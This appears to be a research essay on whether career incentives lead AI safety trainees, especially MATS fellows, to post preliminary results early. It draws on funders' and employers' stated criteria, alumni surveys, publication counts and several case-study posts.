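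Coding tests can give selectors useful information without requiring them to read an applicant's posts, but the tests have limits. In winter 2023–24, MATS paid an outside company to test some applicants' general programming ability. Of the people MATS accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Mentors still turned down some applicants with perfect scores, presumably because they wanted more than programming ability. It is harder to test in an hour whether someone knows which question to ask or when to distrust a result.

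Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has a longer test for applicants who want him as a mentor. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 candidates, some of whom would then enter the full program. In winter 2023–24, he took 30 people into a similar phase, and 10 of them advanced. He chose them mainly by their work in a research sprint, a project done in pairs during the last two weeks.

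In Pal and Park's terms, a sprint is a test with a high τ, because someone who doesn't understand the field will struggle to fake two weeks of research. A candidate in the sprint gains little from an old post, because Nanda can judge new work instead. But a sprint rewards what a pair can find and present in two weeks, which may favor quick results over careful ones. Those who don't get in are also left with a short project, which some may publish to help with their next application. The sprint could therefore still lead to a few posts, even though selection doesn't depend on them.

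The pressure to have something public is therefore probably greatest before the first cut, when selectors have many applicants and know little about each one. The low acceptance rate doesn't show that posts decide who gets through. But if applicants believe they do, people applying in 2025 should have published more beforehand than people applying in 2022, when a third got in.

### What funders ask of individuals

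A trainee who misses out on an extension, or wants to work on her own, can apply directly to a grantmaker. The LTFF made more than 820 grants after 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. An early call for applications listed examples of what the fund might support, including a few months of research on an open problem in AI alignment or strategy, ending in "a few blog posts or videos". Such a grant pays for the posts rather than treating them as evidence that the applicant deserves funding. The researcher publishes because she said she would, so funding can increase the number of posts without any signaling. The examples don't include a required track record. The call referred applicants to write-ups of the fund's past recommendations for more detail on what it liked to fund.

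EA Funds announced in 2026 that the LTFF was closing and that it was starting a Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team. The new fund will mostly make grants below $150,000 to early-stage projects, including those run by individuals, and expects most of them to achieve little or nothing. In the launch announcement, EA Funds gives no criteria for an applicant's track record and doesn't say whether forum posts count. A funder that expects most projects to fail has less reason to require results in advance, but it still has to choose between applicants. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports with examples of what it funded and why, which may help applicants understand what it looks for.

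Individuals applying for Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV of up to two pages and any academic transcripts. They also answer a few other questions and may have a short video interview. Coefficient Giving wants people who have engaged deeply with catastrophic risk or humanity's long-term future, have relevant abilities and have thought critically about their plans. Neither the criteria nor the list of materials mentions forum posts or sets a minimum number of publications.

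An applicant can still list a post on her CV, and it could help when she has only 250 words to explain herself. But the criteria may favor a different kind of post from the one Ines is considering. An essay about why lie detection matters would show engagement with the risks at least as well as a headline number from one small model.

Coefficient Giving's profiles of past recipients also suggest that applicants don't need published alignment research. One recipient was a Microsoft software engineer who had taken an introductory AI safety course, and another had co-founded a biology software company. The research outputs described in both profiles came after the grant. But these are success stories that Coefficient Giving chose to publish, and they don't explain why it selected those people over others. It can be more explicit about past work when it funds organizations. One of its calls for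 proposals lists "Track record (if applicable)" among the main factors.

Application dates may matter as much as selection criteria. Coefficient Giving accepts applications for its career funding all year and tries to decide within six weeks, or sooner if an applicant needs it. Applicants therefore have no shared deadline pushing them to publish in the same week. A trainee with enough savings can finish her checks before applying, so the funder judges a better-tested result.

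Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that also funds AI safety work, reviews applications only after the last day of March, June, September and December. At least three technical advisers read each application before any interview, according to the institute's *AI Safety* page, and the institute aims to decide within eight weeks of the deadline. Suppose Ines wants a Foresight grant instead of an extension. If she applies by March 31, with one check finished, she can expect an answer by late May. She could finish all three checks by the June deadline, but she might not hear until late August, more than four months after her program ends.

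## What laboratories and PhD programs look for in applicants

MATS can ask Ines's mentor about her and read her research plan. A laboratory that closes applications on March 26 starts out knowing much less about her, so a public post could matter more there than it does for the MATS extension. *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic's careers page, advises applicants who have done interesting independent research, written a thoughtful blog post or contributed to open-source software to put it at the top of their resume.

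Anthropic says it cares about what people can do, wherever they learned it. About half of its technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no prior machine-learning experience. An applicant with neither a doctorate nor a job in the field needs other evidence of ability, and a post is one of the quickest kinds to produce.

Two other Anthropic rules add to the pressure. Rejected applicants normally have to wait 12 months before reapplying, unless their experience or skills have materially changed. A weak application in March could keep Ines from reapplying until the following March, although a finished paper might count as a material change. Anthropic also gives no feedback on resumes or interviews. Rejected applicants can't find out whether a post would have helped, so trainees could come to believe that laboratories expect posts even if they don't.

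### Null results and research records

In *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, a job advertisement with a salary range of $315,000 to $560,000, Anthropic seeks people with a strong record of scientific research in any field who have also done some interpretability work. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. A physicist with several papers could meet the interpretability requirement with one short project. Anthropic also wants people who like writing up their results "even when they're null".

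If selectors act on that preference, they weaken one reason to skip checks. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a trainee whose result failed the checks had nothing to post and stayed at a 0.4 chance of selection. Suppose a careful write-up of the failure would raise her chance to 0.5. Finishing the checks first would then give her an average chance of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for posting immediately. But she gets this advantage only if the selector waits for the checks, which the laboratory in March won't do.

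Google DeepMind puts less emphasis on public work. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say that its safety team especially wants people who share its mission, take initiative and work well with others. That list doesn't include posts or papers. They strongly encourage applicants to add a short note on why they would fit and why they want the job, and warn that commitment to the mission is hard to judge from a CV alone. A post about AI risk could show that commitment, but so could the note. In a February 2025 hiring round, Google DeepMind said that research scientists didn't need a PhD if they could show comparable research skill, and that it didn't expect applicants to have read hundreds of posts and papers on alignment.

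Farquhar and Shah say the hiring process usually takes at least a couple of months. If the laboratory in Ines's calendar were as slow, it would decide in late May at the earliest, after her last check, and she could bring the finished result to a late interview. Readers would also have two months to find any flaw in a March post, which makes a careless post riskier than the March deadline suggests. However, the laboratory may reject her at the first screen, within days of reading her resume.

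### Public work as evidence that is hard to fake

In advice he updated in September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, called public research the best credential for newcomers seeking a job, a PhD place or an informal mentor. He thinks good work counts just as much if it comes from an unknown independent researcher as from a student in a prestigious program.

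Nanda describes hiring as an uncertain bet that a manager makes with little information. It is also somewhat adversarial, because every applicant wants to look like the perfect fit. Managers therefore need evidence that is hard to fake, such as a completed project, which shows that the applicant can choose a question, design experiments and finish the work. Nanda adds that productivity and conscientiousness are very hard to assess in an interview, so a public record helps with those too. If the record is good enough, interviewers may only have to confirm that the applicant can write code and run experiments, and that nothing is badly wrong.

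Nanda's training plan would also lead people to publish early. He suggests spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on practice projects lasting one to five days each. He doesn't make writing these up a priority. Research sprints of one or two weeks come next, and he recommends good public write-ups of the ones that went well. Someone who follows this plan could post a result two weeks after thinking of the question.

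Publishing only successful sprints can mislead readers even if each write-up is honest. If a newcomer runs ten sprints looking for effects that don't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, she has about a 40% chance of at least one apparent success. Nanda tells newcomers to treat every result as false until they have tried hard to disprove it, and to be most suspicious of exciting results, because they are false more often than dull ones.

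Nanda says he often thinks well of people who release nuanced negative results, and poorly of those who pretend their results are better than they are. His overall advice is to post results without overstating them. With a reader like him, Ines may do best to publish an early post that openly lists the missing checks.

The invented numbers from before show how much this depends on the reader. Ines again gives her probe even odds of being sound. If the selector doesn't notice a flaw, a confident post gives her a 0.6 chance of the job and a cautious one 0.55, because caveats make the result look less impressive. If the selector does notice a flaw, the confident post leaves her no chance and the cautious one 0.35. An expert notices a flaw 80% of the time and a skimming reader 10% of the time.

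| Who reads it | Confident post | Post that lists the missing checks | No post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Skimming reader | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Ines should post cautiously if her reader is an expert, and a confident post would be worse than not posting. Caveats do her slightly more harm than good if the reader is only skimming. Both readers may sincerely dislike exaggeration, but only the expert can act on that dislike.

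Some of Nanda's recommendations would make careful work easier to recognize. He asks authors to include randomly selected examples, compare a new method with the best simple alternative, share their code, and say which claims they made before seeing the data. A hiring manager can look for most of these in ten minutes, but checking whether the code does what the author thinks it does takes far longer. Nanda is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false. If he can miss errors in projects he helped supervise, a manager reading a stranger's post will miss more.

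Nanda also thinks that a preprint is much easier for outsiders to judge than a blog post, and that it takes little extra work for someone who already has a good post. He thinks newcomers overestimate how good preprints and workshop papers need to be. A trainee who took this advice would treat her post as a draft and keep working on it, which would give her another chance to find mistakes.

### What employers say in surveys and interviews

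*Survey results*, published in September 2025 by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports on a survey of 38 leaders of organizations that work on making advanced AI go well. Respondents strongly emphasized working in public and suggested showing projects, writing posts and comments, making videos, and building useful things with AI. According to 80,000 Hours, this is because employers need to know whether someone can do the work and is energetic and reasonable.

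This supports the idea that employers reward public work, but it provides little evidence about preliminary results. A tested project, a video or a useful tool would satisfy the advice as well as an untested project would. The survey also covered policy and operations jobs, and the summary doesn't include how many of the 38 respondents recommended posts or how they ranked posts against references and work tests.

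In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, mostly about technical research. They said the strongest evidence was having worked with the candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. They gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. Their organizations have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so a hiring mistake does a lot of harm, and they prefer people who need little help from the start.

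A post can't easily show how much help its author needed. Ines might have found the probe's result on her own, or her mentor might have suggested the question, the dataset and the method. The people MATS interviewed wanted to know this, and some complained that even a three-month program is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

MATS selected the organizations from its knowledge of the field and describes the report as a synthesis of impressions. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, because its mentors supply such references. The explanation is still plausible, since a mentor sees far more of a trainee's work than the readers of a post do.

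For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which runs introductory AI safety courses, spoke with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. The managers want people with a strong record who can work independently, "whether through years of professional experience or a few impressive projects". Newcomers can therefore qualify without years of employment. Senior roles demand more, and BlueDot's example of a research lead is a recognized expert with publications and collaborations. Each profile combines answers from several organizations, and the article ends by recommending BlueDot's own course.

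Job listings show how many openings a research post could help with. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each tagged with the main skills required. Many had more than one tag. Research was the most common, at 43%. But among the 645 postings at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, only 37% were tagged research, compared with 49% for information security and 39% for software engineering.

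An interpretability result, then, isn't the obvious thing to show for most of those laboratory jobs. The tags list skills but don't indicate whether an employer would look for them in a paper, a reference or a test. The board also leaves out jobs that organizations fill privately, where a personal recommendation probably matters most.

### References, tests and trials

Employers can learn a lot about applicants from their own hiring process. The stages below come from employers' descriptions and, for part of the Anthropic fellows application, from Built In, a technology careers site.

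| Selector | First materials | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fellows program | Resume, work samples and references | Technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion |
| Google DeepMind, safety team | CV and, ideally, a short note | Short screening interview, about four further interviews and team matching |
| Nanda, as a MATS mentor in 2025 | New research task of about 12 hours | Five-week online phase that ends in a two-week sprint |

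Anthropic's fellows program is where a forum post could most clearly help an applicant. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* lists work samples among the application materials, and a post could serve as one. But Anthropic also checks references at that early stage. It tells applicants that they don't need published papers and that it cares much more about their ability to do research than about credentials. A post might show that ability, but so might the technical assessment, which every applicant who gets that far must take.

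Neel Nanda relies less on applicants' past work. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem and send him a write-up, with up to two more hours for a summary. He accepted existing work but held it to a higher standard, presumably because the applicant might have spent months on it.

Nanda introduced the task to find the best applicants, including people who don't look impressive on paper. Of the eight trainees he supervised in MATS's summer 2025 program, five had little previous experience with interpretability. Since he chose them, this is better evidence of how he selects applicants than any general statement about credentials. He still calls the assessment "super noisy".

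Some of the people MATS Research interviewed wanted four-week work trials solely to assess candidates. An organization could screen four or five times as many people this way, although the candidates would produce less research. A trial would reduce the need for a public post, because the employer could watch the candidate handle a disappointing result. It would also exclude people who can't leave a job or a degree for a month, and they might depend on public work even more if trials became common.

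Posts are also weak evidence of engineering skill. Nanda says that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising. Farquhar and Shah allow candidates to use AI coding agents in every engineering interview and expect that most who refuse to use them will fail. A clear post about a lie-detecting probe might get Ines an interview, but it wouldn't show how well she works in a large codebase.

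References also have weaknesses. The people Teichman interviewed said that general academic letters are of little use because every professor calls their students brilliant. Nanda describes exaggeration in references, especially American ones, as close to lying, and he mainly trusts references from people he knows or from places whose habits he understands. An applicant whose mentor is unknown in the field therefore can't rely on a reference the way Ines can, so she has more to gain from a post, although she also has less help finding its mistakes.

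### PhD admissions

American PhD programs in computer science typically ask for transcripts, a statement of purpose, a CV and about three letters of recommendation. Applicants can mention a forum post in the statement or on the CV. No published study appears to have measured how much this affects admission, in machine learning generally or in alignment.

Nanda lists PhD places among the things that public research can help someone get. But he hires for a company and doesn't have a PhD, so his advice is better evidence about laboratories than about admissions committees. He notes that interpretability researchers care less about peer review than researchers in most academic fields do, and that a conference paper can help people who are starting out and need credentials. A committee with members from several parts of a department will probably find a conference paper easier to judge than a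 post with 200 karma on a site some members have never visited.

This makes the March post less important for Ines's PhD applications. By December she should have finished her checks and submitted a paper for review. Her mentor can also describe in a letter how she handled the possibility that her probe was only detecting long sentences, which may be the best evidence of her judgment. An autumn trainee won't have a reviewed paper by then, so a post may be her only public result, though the trainee's mentor will have watched her work for most of ten weeks.

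A post may have more influence before the formal application, when a student writes to a possible supervisor. Nanda recommends linking to research that builds on the recipient's own work. Language models have made it easier to write a message that merely sounds well informed, but he thinks doing such research still takes real effort. If Ines sent her post to a professor who studies lie detection, that professor would be among the readers most likely to notice its missing control.

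### Stated criteria and actual decisions

Most of this evidence is what selectors say they want. A leader may describe her ideal applicant in a survey and later hire someone a colleague recommended. The surveys also aren't fully independent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of public material on hiring, relies on both the MATS interviews and BlueDot's article for its conclusion that organizations need more senior researchers. Its author warns that many sources are outdated or unreliable, and that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with job performance.

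Results from the Anthropic fellows program give more direct evidence of hiring decisions. Since early 2025, more than 200 fellows have taken part. Over 65% have published work from the program, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time. (Anthropic also reports that over 40% in previous cohorts received offers.) These totals don't show whether publishing helped. If 130 of 200 fellows published and 70 were hired, anywhere from none to all of the 70 could have published. Anthropic's researchers had also supervised the fellows for four months, which could have informed hiring.

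Applicants the reviewers don't know have to get past the first screen without that advantage. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and a few receive thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers very little time for each one. They are likely to skim, which favors striking posts.

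A large program could measure this by hiding posts from first-round reviewers for a random half of the applicants who have them. If 10% of applicants got through with their posts hidden and 15% with them visible, the program would need about 680 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A laboratory filling one job is unlikely to have that many, but a program with several thousand applicants might. The program could also have an expert check each visible post for unsupported claims, then see whether careful posts helped applicants more than careless ones did.

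## What alumni surveys and individual cases show

Anthropic and several hiring managers encourage applicants to show public work, so it is plausible that trainees post more, or sooner, to help their careers. This is the second of the four links. There is some evidence on it, because MATS has surveyed its trainees and alumni several times and LessWrong shows the date of every post. But nobody collected this evidence to find out why trainees publish when they do.

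### What alumni reported in 2024

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. The questions covered their current work, job applications, publications, career plans and the value of each part of the program. Seventy-two alumni answered, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of those who answered, 49 (68%) had published alignment research during or since the program. The share among all alumni could range from 31%, if none of the roughly 85 who didn't answer had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

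The analysis includes five more percentages about these publications but not the number of people each one covers. They can't all be percentages of the 72 respondents. For example, 78% said that their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, which would be 56 of the 72, more than had published anything. The 45% figure for LessWrong posts doesn't fit either, because no whole number of people out of 72 rounds to it. All five figures fit a group of 49, so they probably describe the alumni who had published.

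| Answer | Reported share | Likely number out of 49 | Share of all 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a LessWrong post | 45% | 22 | 31% |
| Publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS | 78% | 38 | 53% |
| MATS sped it up by more than 6 months | 10% | 5 | 7% |
| MATS sped it up by 1–6 months | 14% | 7 | 10% |
| MATS made its quality much higher | 8% | 4 | 6% |

This is an inference, and the 45% could be a share of publications rather than people. Either way, LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication. The survey doesn't distinguish preliminary posts from essays on theory or announcements of finished papers, so the number of preliminary posts could be much lower than 22.

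As many as 12 people said that MATS had brought their publication forward by at least a month, though the true number may be lower because respondents could apparently choose several answers. In the EA Forum version of the analysis, MATS quotes one alum who organized two conferences and said that the program had sped this up by less than six months, sped it up by more than six months, and probably made it possible. Trainees can publish sooner and still be careful, since a mentor who steers a trainee away from a dead end in week two could save her months without her skipping any checks.

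The 8% figure doesn't show that quality was poor, because alumni could also say that it was "somewhat higher", and the analysis doesn't report how many did so for publications. MATS separately asked alumni whether the program had harmed any of their outcomes, giving worse publications as an example, and many said no. One respondent complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken time away from research. None of the criticisms MATS published was about posting too early, though alumni may not have thought of that as harm done by MATS.

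One alum had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quicker ones, but didn't want to produce a write-up just to "get some LW upvotes" and then see it forgotten. Another said that the skills they developed and the workshop paper they wrote at MATS led directly to a job in alignment.

### Publication as a career obstacle

At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, over 60% of trainees considered their publication records an obstacle to a successful career in AI safety, more than chose any other obstacle. Funding came second and had become a bigger worry during the program. One trainee mentioned getting past the resume screen at research laboratories.

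The change over the program is more informative than the 60%. In summer 2023, more trainees were worried about their publication record at the end of the program than at the start, but in winter 2023–24, fewer were. MATS thought the winter trainees had focused more deliberately on publishable projects, instead of changing direction repeatedly or doing work they couldn't publish. If so, trainees were choosing projects partly for what they could publish, which is close to the claim in the second link. But a trainee with a thin record may well want a conference paper, and aiming for one gives her a reason to run more checks.

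Figures from the spring 2024 extension suggest that many trainees did produce such papers. According to MATS, about 75% of the 36 trainees, or 27 people, published their research, whether as a paper, a forum post or a codebase. MATS says in its summary that 57% of the published results were accepted at a conference, which would be about 15 people if each had one result, but later says that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper, or about 21 people. Even the lower number would mean that more than half of those who published passed some kind of peer review.

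The extension retrospective also has the clearest evidence that deadlines affect trainees' work. Submissions closed on May 22, 2024 for NeurIPS and a week later for an interpretability workshop at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. MATS says that such dates tend to be important milestones and shape what trainees focus on. It considered adding more milestones around conference deadlines because some trainees wanted the structure. Conference deadlines can make people hurry, but reviewers then examine the submissions, which doesn't happen after a job deadline like the one Ines faces on March 26.

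MATS asked former extension trainees what advice they would give their successors. One suggestion was to treat publishing and building a good reputation as valuable for future opportunities, so some trainees do see publishing as a career investment. Only 16 people answered the survey at the end of the extension, and 18 took part in the follow-up about five months later. MATS's retrospective doesn't report how many gave this advice or whether by publishing they meant posts.

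### Figures from 2025 and 2026

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. It received 123 responses and analyzed the 106 from people whose most recent cohort was summer 2023 or later. Adding up the cohort results gives 68 people (64%) with at least one publication. This is close to the 68% from the earlier survey, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. In the newer analysis, MATS counted a missing answer as a no and didn't specify whether a forum post counts as a publication.

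When MATS asked how the program had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. (These counts contradict the written summary, which says that alumni mentioned skills less often than connections and resumes.) A stronger resume is the answer most relevant to signaling, but alumni may have been thinking of a post, a paper or the program's name on their resume.

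MATS (2026) warns that the survey's respondents were self-selected and disproportionately engaged and successful, so the results are best read as an upper bound. Some answers may also be miscoded. All 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension appear as working at frontier laboratories, although that extension had barely begun.

A second source doesn't depend on who answers a survey. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* matched applications to a record of trainees' later publications. It grouped people by the last phase they attended, so readers can compare those who left after the main program with those who continued into the extension.

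| Program | Published, main program only | Published, continued into extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In all four cohorts, trainees who continued into the extension were more likely to publish than those who did not (75% versus 59% overall). The extra time and support could explain this, or the trainees who received the extension may have been stronger or had projects that were already going well. If career pressure were the main reason for publishing, one might expect the opposite, since trainees who leave without an extension often need to impress a selector soon. But the record covers papers and citations and probably misses most forum posts, which are what someone in a hurry would write.

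MATS recorded a publication for only 12 of the 87 trainees (about 14%) in its winter 2026 cohort. It says they had had about six months to publish, but the analysis is dated May 10, six weeks after the closing symposium on March 28 (MATS, 2026). The low share fits the general impression that a paper usually takes longer than the main program. The count doesn't show how many of the other 75 had posted early results on a forum.

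No published figure from 2025 or 2026 seems to show how many MATS trainees wrote preliminary posts. In a 2026 call for applicants, MATS reported that its participants had coauthored more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations, but gave no number for posts.

### Why these numbers can't isolate career motives

Suppose Ines publishes her probe result in March and later tells MATS that it wouldn't have happened without the program. She could mean that her mentor suggested the question, that the stipend let her work on it full-time, or that another trainee helped with the code. She could also mean that the approaching application deadline made her write it up. Any of these reasons would put her among the 78%.

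Alumni had good reason to mention the first three. In MATS's 2024 survey, 72% considered mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, 82% said the same of their peers, and 63% had met a research collaborator. One alum praised being able to work for two months without thinking about food or logistics. Any of these benefits could lead people to publish more, even if they already had permanent jobs.

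Mentors also influence what their trainees write. Nanda has his trainees work in pairs on an interpretability paper. He reports that all recent trainees published theirs at a top machine-learning conference as joint first authors, often using an extension to finish. Trainees in his group who write a paper are following the plan they signed up for, whatever they hope it will do for their careers.

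Trainees also differ before they arrive. In the two most recent cohorts that MATS analyzed, the score for an applicant's existing publication record contributed more than any other application score to predicting later publication. Someone who published before the program will probably publish again, even without pressure from selectors.

Comparing trainees with rejected applicants, especially those who only just missed a place, would remove some of these differences. But it would measure the effect of the whole program, because accepted trainees receive the mentor, the money, the peers and the deadlines together. Comparing trainees in the same program who do and don't have a next position would come closer to isolating the career motive, if the two groups had similar mentors and projects.

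MATS could also survey alumni, asking them to name their first public write-up and say which checks were still missing when they published it, whether they had an application pending, and when they would have published if they had already had a job. Alumni may not know or admit their motives, but even imperfect answers would be more useful than another count of publications.

### Four trainees' projects and what came after

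Individual histories can show the order of events, which the surveys leave out. In February 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described a set of strange tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads as single units. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could behave bizarrely when someone typed one of them. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's answers vary at a setting where they should always be the same. Rumbelow and Watkins had done the work at MATS over the previous two months. MATS lists both as its fellows, Rumbelow under the surname Cooper. The post has 18 citations.

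They openly reported an effect they couldn't yet explain, calling it a "mysterious failure mode" and saying that the variation shouldn't happen in theory. Readers could check the main claim by typing a token into the model. That kind of result loses little from early publication, because a single clear example proves that the effect exists. By contrast, a reader can't tell from one successful example whether the probe behind Ines's 94% detects lies or long sentences.

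Waiting another month to work on the explanation would also have kept readers from seeing the effect in ChatGPT. Nine days after the post appeared, the authors added that ChatGPT seemed to have been patched, although the odd behavior persisted in OpenAI's playground, a page for testing its models. They published more technical details separately. On February 26, three weeks after the original post, another LessWrong user posted a mechanistic explanation for similar tokens in GPT-2. Commenters also debated whether a 2019 paper had already used the same approach to generating prompts.

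The post may have helped its authors' careers, but there is little evidence that they published it for that reason. In a LessWrong comment, Rumbelow said she was considering pursuing an idea after MATS and would need a couple of cofounders. Attention also helps someone who hopes to start an organization, though hiring deadlines matter less to her.

A second well-known project from that winter's program studied a maze-solving network. Its main post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, appeared on LessWrong on March 11, 2023, and has 334 karma. Ten days earlier, the team had posted predictions for what seem to be the same experiments, a careful step that makes it harder to claim afterwards that one expected the result. A post with statistics on the agent's behavior followed on April 20 and has 46 karma. The posts are tagged as connected with MATS, but the tag doesn't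 show which team members were trainees.

The third case concerns sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope these features are easier to interpret than the raw activity. On July 17, 2023, the user Hoagy claimed in the title of a post that sparse coding "beats alternatives". A post on September 21 presented the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* under the same title. The July post has 57 karma and the September post has 159.

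The later, fuller write-up earned more attention here, but the first maze post outscored its follow-up, and the 2025 research note on chains of thought outscored the paper. Readers in these examples didn't consistently favor either the early or the finished version, so if selectors noticed posts through karma, a trainee couldn't have known in advance which version would help her more.

Marius Hobbhahn's case has the clearest link to a next job. He trained under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in winter 2022–23. In early February 2023, he published two LessWrong posts on consecutive days, one about memorization and double descent and one about maximal data dimension. Both titles began with "More findings on", which suggests he was reporting work in installments. The posts have 53 and 27 karma. He is now chief executive of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

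In a profile published by MATS, Hobbhahn says that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without the program. He says founders need to know and trust one another, and MATS let them get acquainted and watch each other's research without committing to anything. He credits daily contact with future colleagues, who could see far more of his work than a reader of two posts could, though his posts may also have contributed.

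### The posts nobody remembers

These cases are very unrepresentative. SolidGoldMagikarp has 675 karma, while the seven posts from July 18 and 19, 2022, on LessWrong's MATS page have a median of 19. People choose the famous posts as examples because others tested, cited or built on them, and they rarely mention posts that failed or attracted no readers.

Studying only the posts that people remember can understate how often trainees' preliminary posts are flawed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that trainees write 100 posts, of which 30 have a serious flaw. Three years later, people still remember 30% of the sound posts but only 10% of the flawed ones, which makes 21 sound posts and 3 flawed ones. Anyone who studied only those 24 posts would put the failure rate at 12.5%, less than half the true rate of 30%. The error would go the other way if flawed posts became notorious, but most errors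 in a newcomer's post probably don't attract that kind of attention.

The same problem affects careers. A trainee who now runs an organization is much easier to trace than one who published a hasty result, received no interviews and left the field. MATS also chose Hobbhahn's profile to show what the program can do. To estimate how often preliminary posts fail or lead to jobs, someone would have to draw posts at random from each cohort, including those with six karma, and find out what happened to each author.

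### When trainees post

No public dataset appears to match the dates of trainees' posts with program or application deadlines. LessWrong's MATS tag page is a partial substitute, but it includes posts by mentors and alumni and omits any that nobody tagged.

The seven posts from July 2022 look like work for a deadline within the program. One author published two of them within a minute of each other. Two of the seven have "distillation" in the title, and one of those is labeled as being for MATS. A distillation is a clear explanation of somebody else's ideas, so it isn't a preliminary result.

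Three posts about interpretability appeared on August 23 and 24, 2024. That summer, MATS still expected trainees to apply for outside funding midway through the program. If the authors were in the summer cohort, the posts probably came too late to support those applications. The posts could still have helped with job or PhD applications later in the year.

*MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) dates the summer 2025 program's closing symposium to August 22. Among the posts that LessWrong lists first on its MATS page, here is a rough count of the research posts from around that date.

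| Four-week period in 2025 | Research posts |
|---|---|
| June 27 to July 24 | 2 |
| July 25 to August 21 | 6 |
| August 22 to September 18 | 3 |

The increase before the symposium is small. If 11 posts fell at random across the three periods, six or more would land in the middle one about 12% of the time. A real increase could come from trainees finishing work for the symposium, applying for the extension at about the same time, or wanting jobs in the autumn. The extension seems the least likely to reward a post, since MATS didn't ask for one in the application rules.

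MATS is well placed to study whether application deadlines affect when trainees post, because it has already linked individual trainees' applications to their later papers. It could add the dates of each trainee's forum posts and the date she secured her next position. Trainees would have to supply the deadlines for their outside applications, which neither MATS nor LessWrong can see. Someone could then check whether a trainee was more likely to post in the two weeks before one of her deadlines than in the two weeks after, and whether that difference disappeared once she had a job.

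## What mentors and critics say about the pressure to publish

It is hard to tell from surveys and posting dates whether career pressure harms trainees' research. Some people who supervise trainees, run programs or read the results have argued about this in public. Few offered data, and most have a stake in the answer, so their observations need to be separated from their conclusions.

### A mentor who asked for less output

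In late 2025, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, complained in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who start organizations. He acknowledged his conflict of interest. Commenters on his post were soon discussing whether MATS's trainees were getting better or worse.

One participant was a MATS mentor, apparently Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. The mentor mentioned an internship with Owain Evans in 2017. Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a position at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for that year, and Ngo has written that he interned there before joining DeepMind.

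Ngo walked around MATS's latest poster showcase and thought that a large majority of the projects had pursued "shallow" investigations. He conceded that deep work is hard to complete in three months, but he saw few projects even heading in that direction. He blamed incentives, writing in the discussion that mentors may want trainees to think carefully, but "the scholars' careers will benefit most from legible projects".

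He said he had only skimmed the posters in the room, and the career explanation is his inference. The posters may reflect mentors' tastes more than trainees' career worries, since mentors usually propose or approve the projects and many of them want experiments. An applicant with no technical background wrote in the same discussion that it had been incredibly difficult to find a mentor who would let a newcomer simply think and write for a while. Most seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

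Ngo's complaint is also more about shallow work than unsound work. If Ines ran every check on her probe and reported the result accurately, he might still find the project shallow, because it wouldn't explain what lying is or why a model does it. He doesn't seem to have had forum posts in mind either. He recalled spending his internship with Evans mostly sitting and thinking, and said it had produced some blog posts "but nothing particularly legible". If blog posts like these don't count as legible, pressure to be legible would push trainees toward tidy experiments and papers, and perhaps away from exploratory posts.

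MATS's *Richard Ngo* page describes his projects as highly abstract, philosophical and exploratory work on how agents combine into larger agents. Someone with those interests will probably find most empirical posters shallow, regardless of why they were made.

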